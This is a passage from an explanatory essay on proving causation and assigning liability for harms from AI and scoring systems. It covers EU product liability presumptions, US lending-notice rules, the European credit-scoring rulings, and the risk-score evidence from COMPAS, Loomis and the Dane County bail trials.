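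If the court requires evidence in a form that's easier to understand, the developer can't satisfy a disclosure order by sending the worker a million lines of sensor readings. The recitals also allow courts to ask for new documents that compile or classify existing evidence. They don't mention new experiments, so it's uncertain whether a court could order the developer to replay the accident with a plain jacket. If it can't, the worker will need the recordings and his own expert.

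The rule on excessive difficulties (step 5) is the most important for AI. The recitals list machine learning among the reasons a case may be too complex, and give as an example a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to argue that the difficulty exists, but doesn't have to prove it. He also doesn't have to describe which features of the system make the link hard to establish, which would often require the explanation he lacks.

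The law firm Freshfields thinks this rule is remarkably generous to claimants and may in practice reverse the burden of proof. A court could skip difficult technical evidence by declaring the case too complex, and "likely" is a low standard. The directive gives no figure, but suppose a court treated 60% as likely. If there is a 60% chance that the truck was defective and, if so, a 60% chance that the defect caused the injury, the chance of both is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. A court that presumed both would hold the developer liable even though a defect probably didn't cause the injury.

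This is a real drawback, but the rule applies only if the claimant's difficulties remain after disclosure, a limit that Freshfields gives little weight. If a developer hands over good records and a clear account of the accident, the worker may no longer face excessive difficulty, and he then has to prove his case in the usual way. He could therefore lose the presumption because of an explanation that seems clear but is misleading.

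### Rebutting the presumption with a replay

Suppose the court presumes that slow recognition caused the injury. The developer replays the accident in a simulator and shows that the truck would have hit the worker even if it had recognised him promptly. An expert for the worker runs the simulator with different settings:

| Speed and brakes in the replay | Slow recognition | Prompt recognition |
|---|---|---|
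| Both as they were | 5.5 m, hits him | 4 m, hits him |
| Brakes repaired, speed as it was | 4 m, hits him | 2.5 m, stops |
| Both corrected | 2.5 m, stops | 1 m, stops |

All of the results are correct, but the developer would choose the top row, or perhaps the bottom one, where its software is slow and nobody gets hurt. The worker would choose the middle row, the only one in which the software determines whether the truck hits him.

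Whether the top row rebuts the presumption depends on the meaning of "causal link", which the directive doesn't define. Under a strict but-for test, the developer wins. Under Wright's NESS test, slow recognition is still a cause, because it was enough for a collision when combined with just the speed or just the brakes. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when somebody else's act also caused the damage, but this rule helps only once the court has accepted the defect as one of the causes. National courts will have to decide what counts as a causal link, perhaps with guidance from the EU's Court of Justice.

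A log that recorded prompt recognition and immediate braking would be a much stronger rebuttal, because it would mean the alleged defect was absent. It also wouldn't depend on anyone's choice of comparison. In general, courts should trust a rebuttal explanation more if the claimant's expert can change its settings and rerun it.

The developer may also have trouble getting the evidence. It needs the employer's speed settings and the contractor's brake records, but the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

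### Losses the directive leaves out

None of this would help the loan applicant. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work. The recitals exclude purely financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination as grounds for a claim. An AI system can therefore wrongly refuse a thousand loans or reject job applicants because of their sex without making its developer liable under these rules. The victims have to use other laws, such as those on data protection or discrimination. The directive also excludes property used only for work, so the warehouse couldn't claim for its damaged shelves.

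An explanation can also start the time limit for suing. An injured person has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should reasonably have known, about the damage, the defect and who could be liable. If an engineer tells the worker that the software was slow to recognise him, the worker may no longer be able to say he didn't know about the defect. In any case, most claims expire ten years after the product went on the market.

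Member states have to put all this into national law by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, people there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, because a directive binds governments. CMS's *Product Liability reform* notes that Northern Ireland will adopt the directive by the same date, so an injured person in Belfast may have rights that someone in London lacks.

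### Rules that lawmakers dropped, delayed or proposed

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove the fault, and that the output caused the damage. The presumption would have covered the causal link that people outside the company find hardest to explain, and the directive could have helped some victims whose losses the product rules exclude.

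The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, but the argument has since resumed. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament in which Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law. One of them compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

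The comparison with a phone charger works for physical injuries, which the product directive already covers. It works less well for refused loans, where the dispute is often about whether anything went wrong. The AI Act doesn't solve this problem, because it mainly regulates what companies must do and gives victims no general right to compensation.

Article 86 of the Act gives some people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The affected person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. For the loan applicant, the explanation might include the threshold and the officer's power to override, which explanations based on a model's inputs leave out. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article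 86, but lawmakers have since delayed a core part of the Act, so anyone relying on the article also has to check the amended timetable for high-risk systems.

In Britain, the strict liability rules date from 1987 and were written for physical goods. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, proposes extending them to software and AI systems. It also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and a way of sharing risk between the parties where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. The commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027.

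British institutions disagree about how urgently the law needs to change. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that English law already has the tools it needs. But *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls the law "patchy and confused" and warns that some people harmed by AI will get no redress. Both can be right, because the taskforce asks whether judges could apply the existing rules to AI, while the committee is concerned with whether victims can find out what happened and get a remedy.

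The US state of Colorado has a 2026 rule on dividing fault between developers and deployers. A causal calculation wouldn't settle such a division by itself. Degrees of responsibility don't add up to 100%. Shapley shares do, but they don't measure fault.

### Should an injured person need an explanation at all?

Some scholars regard presumptions as a poor substitute for understanding. Grozdanovski (2024) argues that people need explanations of AI systems to prove what caused a harm. On this view, a right to evidence is worth little unless the parties can use the evidence to understand the causes and argue their case effectively. The worker might win compensation through a presumption and never learn why the truck failed to detect him. If the developer offered a rebuttal he couldn't follow, he would be unable to contest it.

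The argument for presumptions or strict liability is that injured people can't wait for researchers to work out why a model failed. The company that built it may not know, and researchers can find thousands of different explanations that each fit a very small network perfectly. It seems unfair to make the victim bear that uncertainty when the developer chose to sell the system and earns money from it.

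The choice of rule also affects what records developers keep. Suppose trucks injure 100 workers in a year, and slow recognition caused 40 of the injuries. With poor records, the workers can prove only 4 of those 40 cases. With good records, they can prove 30. If the law presumes a defect and a causal link in every case, a developer with poor records can't rebut any of them, while one with good records can rebut the 60 that it didn't cause. Under a third rule, the developer pays for every injury that involves its trucks:

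| Rule | Injuries the developer pays for, with poor records | With good records |
|---|---|---|
| The worker has to prove the cause | 4 | 30 |
| The court presumes it unless the developer rebuts | 100 | 40 |
| The developer pays whatever the cause | 100 | 100 |

If workers have to prove the cause, keeping good records means the developer makes 26 extra payments, so it has a strong reason not to keep them. Under the presumption, the same records save it 60 payments. If the developer had to pay for every injury, it would want to prevent accidents but would have no such reason to keep records. It would also pay for 60 injuries that had other causes, and employers would have less reason to keep speeds down.

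These invented figures favour the presumption, but they assume that developers rebut it only in cases where they didn't cause the harm. If a developer could also use a well-chosen replay to rebut it in half of the other 40 cases, it would pay for only 20, fewer than under the rule that makes workers prove the cause. The EU's presumption is also narrower than the one in the table, because the claimant first has to make the claim plausible and show that the defect or the causal link is likely. Freshfields expects some defendants to disclose too much in order to avoid the presumption. Claimants might struggle to get through it all, but that's probably better for them than getting no documents.

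Contracts can weaken these incentives. The Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that large developers are too free to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. A developer that has done this has less reason to keep records or explain its system, since the deployer will pay. Under the directive, no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes the injured person, though businesses can still make some agreements among themselves about who ultimately pays.

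The law could also tie liability to explainability, for example by letting only developers of explainable systems argue that they took proper care. This would reward developers for using readable models where they work well. But a court would need a way to recognise a good explanation, and a developer could satisfy a weak test with software that always produces a plausible story. The directive attaches consequences to something easier to check. If the law requires a truck to record its operation and the truck has no means of doing so, the court presumes a defect without having to judge the quality of an explanation.

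## In lending, does the stated reason for a refusal show who is at fault?

The refused loan applicant may never win compensation, but a lender in the United States would have to give her its main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. This requirement is in Regulation B, which puts into practice the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law against discrimination in lending. The lender must notify her within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Lawyers call the refusal letter an adverse action notice.

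The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official interpretation of it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, because it looks odd. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can list "length of residence" without adding that she had lived there too briefly.

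Regulation B also rules out some answers that are true but unhelpful. According to the text quoted on BankersOnline, telling an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score, or that the lender followed its internal standards, is not enough. As a result, the letter will mostly contain facts about the applicant. The lender could add that its managers had raised the qualifying score to 650, but the rule does not require it to.

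The loan officer probably won't appear in the letter either. When a lender combines scoring with human judgement, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. Our applicant failed at the scoring stage, so the reasons must be factors in the formula.

### How a lender picks reasons from a score

The CFPB doesn't require one method for choosing the principal reasons, but it describes two that it accepts. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average and reports the factors where she fell furthest below it. One method uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

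With some invented averages, the two methods rank our applicant's reasons differently:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80 | 90 | 140 |
| Missed payments | −80 | −40 | −40 |

The applicant is 40 points short on missed payments whichever average she is compared with. She is only 10 points short on income compared with people who just passed, so missed payments come first, but 60 points short compared with everybody, which puts income first. A lender that uses only two factors would presumably list both. But a model may use hundreds, and the CFPB thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, so the choice of average can decide which reasons she sees.

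This is the baseline problem that affects feature attributions. For a formula that adds up its terms, the shortfalls in the table equal the Shapley values calculated against those averages. For a more complicated model, the lender has to choose an attribution method as well as an average. The CFPB accepts other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of either standard method, which gives lenders considerable choice.

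### A correct reason based on a false record

Suppose the lender uses the first method and gives "missed payments" as its main reason. That is accurate, because the formula counted two missed payments, and they lowered her score more than her income did. But her correct record would show one missed payment, exactly the average for people who just passed, so the whole 40-point shortfall comes from the credit bureau's error. The lender has still met Regulation B's requirement to be accurate about its own scoring.

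A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps her find the error by requiring a lender that relied on a credit report to tell her so. RegAlert lists what else she must receive, including the name and address of the agency that supplied the report and notice of her right to a free copy. In that copy, she can see the payment wrongly recorded as missed. The CFPB treats this duty to disclose as separate from the lender's duty under ECOA, so a lender can't satisfy ECOA by telling her that it used a credit report or by listing the key factors behind her credit score.

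The lender also has to tell her that the credit bureau did not make the decision and cannot give her the specific reasons for it. This is true, and it stops her from wasting time asking the bureau for them. But she could easily take it to mean that the bureau did not contribute to the refusal, when the statement covers only who made the decision.

Even if she gets the entry corrected, the lender will refuse her again, this time giving her income as the main reason. Both letters would accurately attribute the refusals to facts about her, but she would not learn from either one that she would have passed at the 620 cutoff the software company recommended.

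### Lenders that cannot explain their own models

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they still had to give specific reasons for a refusal when they used complex algorithms, and that they could not excuse themselves by saying the model was too complicated to understand. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on the government's sample form when it was not the real one.

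The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. It also lists a circular about how credit bureaus should investigate disputed entries, which would have been useful to our applicant. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency's statement that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but that the agency should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

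The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so a lender with an opaque model must still disclose the actual reasons for a refusal. A lender that bought its model can't send the applicant to the developer for those reasons. But lenders no longer have a clear official warning that complexity is no defence, and enforcement has probably weakened somewhat.

### When a score counts as the decision

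European law puts more of the duty to explain on whoever calculates the score. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented.

Companies that sell credit scores could try to avoid this by saying that they only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected that argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German scoring company. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in people's protection. The bank usually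 can't explain a score it didn't calculate, and the company that could explain it would have no duty to.

Whether a lender draws strongly on a score is a causal question, and the lender's files can help answer it. If officers approve only 2 in every 100 applicants with failing scores, the score practically decides the outcome, but that is much harder to say if they approve 40. The Court gave no figure. If an officer can override the score but never does, the score would probably still count as the decision.

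In the invented case the lender ran the formula itself, so any automated decision was the lender's own. If the software company had held the applicant's data and sent the lender only the number 600, the company might have been the one that made the decision and had to explain it. The lender still wouldn't be cleared, because its managers would have chosen to rely on the score and to require 650.

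### Who answered for a refused €10 phone contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract at €10 a month. An automated credit assessment by the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. It was easy to trace the refusal to the score but difficult to find out what had produced the score.

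Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the GDPR because it had not given her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, or at least had not properly explained why it couldn't. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to, although the company had told her nothing more.

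When CK challenged the city, a second court noticed that the score the company had disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, although the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court saw clear indications that the disclosed information was false. It said a right to information would be useless if companies could satisfy it with incorrect information, and it asked the CJEU what she was entitled to.

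The CJEU held that she has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation should let people check that their data are correct and contest the decision. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that a company claiming trade secrecy may still have to give the protected information to an authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

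A counterfactual explanation would have been easy for CK to understand, but it would not by itself have revealed that the disclosed score didn't match the real assessment. An expert appointed by the second court proposed a better check, in which the company would list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers so that she could see whether its account was consistent. Such a list contains other people's data, which is one reason a court might have to examine it for her.

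Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to answer in court, but only for failing to explain the score. Nobody in these proceedings decided whether the score was wrong, or whether the phone company should have relied on it for such a small contract. The CJEU's ruling came more than five years after the first court found in CK's favour.

American law requires the business that chose to use the score to give reasons, while these two European rulings can require them from the business that knows how the score was produced. Our applicant would benefit from both, because only the lender can explain the threshold of 650, and only the credit bureau can explain how a payment she made was recorded as missed.

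### Discrimination through a postcode

An accurate reason can also conceal discrimination. Suppose the lender starts deducting 20 points from the score of anyone who lives in the east of a town. The town has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Each earns 50 thousand and has one missed payment, which gives a score of 660 before the deduction. Those in the east drop to 640 and fail.

| | Live in the east | Refused with the deduction | Refused without it |
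|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Group B | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The formula contains no variable for group, so changing an applicant's group but not their address leaves the score the same. The direct effect of group on refusals is therefore zero. But suppose that group affects where people live, for example because landlords in the west used to turn group B away. Then group has an indirect effect through postcode, which acts as a proxy for group, and this effect accounts for the whole difference of 60 percentage points. By contrast, the protected trait had a direct effect at Alice's bank, which rejected women without checking their credit.

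Each of the 80 refused applicants in group B would receive a letter that accurately gave the postcode as a reason. None of them could discover the pattern from their letter, because seeing it requires comparing refusals across the two groups.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed a test for individual cases in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group and everything that depends on group had changed accordingly. Applying the test in the town means asking where a refused applicant from group B would have lived as a member of group A. If the groups are otherwise alike, 20 of the 100 people in group B would then have lived in the east. If all 20 are among the 80 who live there now, 60 of the refusals would not have happened. If all 20 are among those who now live in the west,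 none of the 80 would have been refused. So the refusal was counterfactually unfair to between 60 and 80 of them, and nobody can say exactly which. The same kind of ambiguity made it hard to say whose diabetes Lipitor had caused.

The test can also count a decision as unfair when the lender is not the source of the unfairness. Suppose the credit bureau has corrected our applicant's record, and her score is 640. Suppose also that her employer underpays women, and a man in her job would earn 45 thousand instead of 40. As a man she would have scored 650 and got the loan, so the refusal fails the test, even though the lender treated her exactly as it would treat a man who earned 40 thousand. Most people would blame the employer more, although the lender passes on the effect of the underpayment. Some researchers therefore separate the causal paths from sex to the decision and count only those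 they consider unfair, so somebody has to judge each path before doing the calculation.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised disparate impact, or the "effects test". A practice that looked neutral but fell disproportionately on a protected group could be unlawful even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it served a legitimate business need that could not reasonably be met as well in a less unequal way. If A and B were racial groups, the postcode deduction would have been an obvious candidate for this test.

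The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed liability based only on a practice's effects. The new text covers neutral criteria only if they work as proxies that a lender designed or applied "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected trait. The CFPB reasons that ECOA, unlike some other discrimination laws, does not mention the effects of a practice. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA allows liability for effects alone.

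The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to the change. Many opponents argued that the effects test matters especially for AI models, where intention is hard to prove. The CFPB replied that intentional proxies remain unlawful, and that the old test might burden AI developers and discourage models that could widen access to credit. It added that, in any case, Congress had chosen the limit.

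The CFPB may be right about what Congress wrote, but the change makes causal evidence much less useful to refused applicants. Anyone with the lender's files can show that the deduction accounts for the 60-point gap, and under the old test the lender then had to justify the deduction. Under the new test, applicants also have to show why the managers introduced it. An analysis of the model can't establish that by itself, but it can provide clues. For example, if the model predicted repayment just as well without the postcode, the managers would have trouble naming an honest reason for including it.

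Financial Services Perspectives (2026) notes that the new rule does not affect disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act or similar state laws. A postcode deduction might therefore be unlawful in a mortgage model but lawful, at least under ECOA, in a car-loan model.

The courts may also reverse the change. Fair-housing groups and two firms sued in Washington in May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule, which took effect on 21 July. Written arguments in that case run until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second lawsuit on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

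### Can anyone switch a person's race or sex?

The calculations for the town treated group as a variable that one can change while the rest of the model responds. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to this in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). A causal diagram with an arrow from sex to income assumes that sex is separate from a woman's pay and work and causes them. They argue that such features are part of what it is to be a woman in a particular society. If so, one can't change sex while holding those features fixed, just as one can't change whether a chess piece is a bishop without changing how it moves.

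In the town, living in the segregated east may be part of what belonging to group B means. The split between a direct effect of zero and an indirect effect of 60 points would then depend on how someone chose to draw the diagram, and no fact would make that choice correct or incorrect.

Kasirzadeh and Smart raise a related problem in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021). Before anyone says what would have happened to an applicant had she been of another race, they need to specify what they take race to be and which imagined situation they are comparing with the real one. For example, they need to say whether she would have had the same parents or gone to the same school. Different answers lead to different verdicts about the same loan, so a finding of fairness may mean very little if the researcher leaves these questions open.

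One reply is to change only what the lender sees. An auditor can submit two applications that differ only in whether the applicant is marked as a man or a woman, and compare the decisions. This test doesn't require a theory of what sex is, and it would have exposed both Alice's bank and the hypothetical lender Bob. But it detects only direct effects, so it would find nothing in the town, where the formula never uses the applicant's group.

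To find out who is responsible, it is more useful to consider what would happen if the lender's rule changed and the applicants stayed the same. Without the postcode deduction, refusals fall from 80 to 0 in group B and from 20 to 0 in group A. This comparison doesn't require anyone to imagine an applicant as a member of another group, and it identifies a decision that particular managers made and could have made differently.

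Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection still applies here, because the comparison doesn't show whether the managers did wrong. The same comparison would show that dropping income from the formula helps women whose employers underpay them, yet few people would blame a lender for asking what an applicant earns. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want people to argue openly about which practices are unfair to a group, instead of expecting to settle the question with a causal diagram.

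## In sentencing and bail, can anyone show that a risk score changed the decision?

A lender's formula normally decides an application unless somebody steps in, but in a criminal court a judge makes the decision, and a risk score is one document in the file. A defendant who thinks a score led to an unfair sentence therefore has to find out both what produced the score and whether the judge would have decided differently without it.

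### What produced a COMPAS score?

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that predicts whether people will commit further crimes. It scores each person from 1 to 10 based on their criminal file and their answers in an interview. Its developer, Northpointe, treats the formula as a trade secret.

In 2016 ProPublica compared defendants' COMPAS risk scores in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Its analysis, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reports that 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of the white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28% of the black defendants.

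These error rates don't show that race affected anyone's score. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) found that a model using only age would be as unfair as COMPAS by the same measure. But ProPublica also made a claim closer to a causal one. After adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later offending, it found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

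Rudin and colleagues challenged that adjustment by trying to reconstruct part of the formula. Northpointe described the score in its documentation as a weighted sum in which each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. If so, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history, would lie on a straight line, but they lay on a curve. The score fell by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, but only 0.021 a year after 50. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted this age effect, they found that the rest of the score did not necessarily depend on race.

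They criticise ProPublica for assuming a straight-line relationship between age and risk score. This isn't quite fair, because ProPublica's published model sorted people into three age bands. But the middle band runs from 25 to 45, and they estimate that the score keeps falling throughout it. If the black defendants in that band were younger on average, an effect of age could appear in ProPublica's results as an effect of race. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a data error that had raised the apparent reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, though it hardly affected the error rates for people who did not reoffend.

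Outsiders could not settle the argument. Rudin and colleagues had no data on any of the 22 questionnaire items about education, work and drug use, and they acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their reconstruction. Northpointe rejected ProPublica's claims, but nobody else could check its account, and the documentation seems to have been wrong about age. People could still disagree even if they had the full formula, because one question asks how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. The answer could act as a proxy for poverty or race, much as the postcode did in the lending example.

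Secrecy causes a more immediate problem for someone whose record contains a mistake. New York's parole board refused to release a prisoner called Glenn Rodríguez after COMPAS had rated him high risk. He disputed one answer on his questionnaire but couldn't learn how much weight it carried. Unlike the loan applicant, he had no formula, so he couldn't work out whether correcting the answer would have left him in the same risk category or made him look like a good candidate for release. According to Rudin and colleagues, other people have received COMPAS scores based on incorrect criminal histories and had no way to correct them after the decision.

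If Rodríguez had known the weight, he would have known what his score should have been. He would still have needed to show that the board would have decided differently.

### A sentence that "would have been exactly the same"

The best-known case on whether a score affected a sentence is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales. The report also included a warning that such scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison.

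The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his history under supervision), and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". The sentences totaled six years of confinement and five of supervision. When Loomis asked for a new hearing, the judge replied that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider a COMPAS score as long as the score does not determine the outcome, and found that this judge had given the score "little or no weight". In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may consider a score but may not rely on it. Wisconsin's lawyers drew a similar distinction in their *Brief in Opposition* (Schimel and Tseytlin, 2017) to the US Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case.

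The sentencing judge's reply is a but-for claim, and it may well be true. But a score can contribute to a sentence without being a but-for cause of it. Suppose a judge refuses probation whenever at least two of three things count against it: a serious crime, a bad record under supervision and a high risk score. All three count against this defendant. Without the score, the other two would still be enough, so the judge can honestly say that the score made no difference. The judge could say the same about the crime or the record. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, each of the three has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

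The judge also compared the actual sentence with the one he would have given if the report had contained no score. Someone like Rodríguez needs a comparison with a report that contained a lower score, because a low score might have influenced a judge even if leaving the score out would have made no difference.

The judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without the risk score is also weak evidence, although there is no reason to suspect dishonesty. The judge made it after Loomis had challenged the sentence, when any other answer would have undermined the sentence. Several experiments have found that people are poor at noticing how much algorithmic advice influences them.

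The written record cannot show whether the score changed the decision either. *Loomis* requires judges to explain which other factors independently support the sentence, which is a sensible protection because it stops a judge from sending someone to prison on a score alone. But every judge who follows the rule will produce a record that makes the score look unnecessary, even if it changed the sentence.

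### The Dane County trial

A better test is to let judges see the score in some cases and not in others. Researchers did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool for decisions about release before trial. The PSA uses age and eight facts about charges and criminal history. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and it flags a raised risk of violence. A second step turns these ratings into a nonbinding recommendation.

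From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court officials called commissioners received the PSA in a randomly selected half of first hearings, and so did the lawyers on both sides. The commissioners chose between cash bail, which a person has to pay to be released, and a signature bond, which costs nothing.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 1,891 early cases and found that decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases without the PSA and 75.5% with it. The PSA did not make the decisions significantly more accurate. If the county had followed every recommendation, it would have demanded cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

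Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, published the final results. The PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. These are the figures for people who scored 5 for the risk of a new arrest:

| | Signature bond | Bail of $500 or less | Higher bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the PSA | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Without the PSA | 58% | 19% | 23% |

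New arrests (28% with the PSA and 27% without), missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly. Danser and colleagues' best guesses are that the PSA did not distinguish risk well in Dane County and that bail hardly affected behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would have misbehaved on a signature bond but not on low cash bail.

### What the average leaves open for one defendant

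The trial is good evidence that the PSA changed some bail decisions, but it can't identify which ones, just as a drug trial can't show which patients the drug made ill. Of every 100 defendants who scored 5, 55 had to pay cash bail when the commissioner saw the PSA, compared with 42 when the commissioner didn't. If the PSA never made a commissioner more lenient towards anyone in this group, it changed the decision for 13 of the 55, or 24%. If it made commissioners harsher towards some people and more lenient towards others, the share is higher, and on these figures it could be as high as 100%.

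A defendant who had to prove that the PSA more likely than not changed the decision could therefore easily fail. Yet if the trial's estimate is right, the PSA did change the decision for at least 13 in every 100 people with that score.

Details of a particular hearing can provide weak evidence that a score changed the decision. PBS Wisconsin reports that a commissioner called one 2018 bail decision a "close call" and followed the PSA's recommendation of a signature bond. A score is more likely to change a close decision than an easy one, but this commissioner might have chosen the signature bond without it.

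Recent work gives further reasons not to apply the average to an individual. In the early Dane County data, a single judge saw the PSA in every second case. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that a judge who wants to be consistent might largely ignore a score that is available only half the time, but pay more attention to one that came with every file. The trial would then underestimate the effect of using the PSA routinely. There is no longer a comparison group, because Dane County has provided the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody since January 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

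Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a Texas county that introduced risk assessment from one day to the next. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but the effect did not last beyond two months. The chance that a score changed a defendant's outcome may therefore depend on how new the tool was at the time.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what an individual defendant would need. It analyses 9,855 cases from a similar trial in Utah, where judges made the first bail decision from paper files without a hearing. The researchers had everything the judges saw, including the police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Judges demanded cash bail where the tool favoured release in 52.7% of all cases when they were not shown the PSA, and in 46.1% when they could see its recommendation.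 With the complete files, researchers can compare defendants who would have looked alike to a judge, which is much better than comparing defendants who merely share a score, although they are still comparing different people.

Imai and colleagues also point out that a risk score predicts only what a person will do if released without bail. A high score doesn't show whether cash bail would prevent another arrest or the person would be arrested again either way. A judge who justifies bail by pointing to a high score therefore hasn't explained why bail would help. Whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah depended on the values the researchers assumed. The greater the burden they assigned to cash bail, the better the decisions made with the PSA looked.

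### Eight judges and a hypothetical defendant

Perhaps judges would use a score more carefully if they understood what had produced it. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) tested this with eight sitting judges from two states that use the PSA. Each judge spent about an hour on a video call, thinking aloud while deciding whether to release invented defendants based on real cases from Iowa. After each decision, the researchers showed the judge a counterfactual explanation, which listed single changes to the defendant's record that would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient. They then asked whether the judge wanted to change the decision.

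All eight judges at first mistook the hypothetical changes for real ones. One thought that a defendant with two missed court dates now had only one. Others could not see how the same person's record could have changed in both directions at once. When the researchers told them that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges went back to their original decisions and ignored the explanations. The second group of four had extra training, and nearly all could say what the explanations meant, but they responded the same way when they looked at a case.

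The researchers had hoped that judges would notice when a small change to a defendant's record led to a very different recommendation, and would trust the PSA less as a result. Only one judge described doing anything like this. Yacoby and colleagues suspect legal training is the reason. Judges often ask what would have happened if a person had acted differently, but they aren't used to imagining a different record to test a formula. The researchers also think that mistaking a hypothetical conviction for a real one could violate a defendant's rights, so a badly presented explanation may do more harm than giving no explanation.

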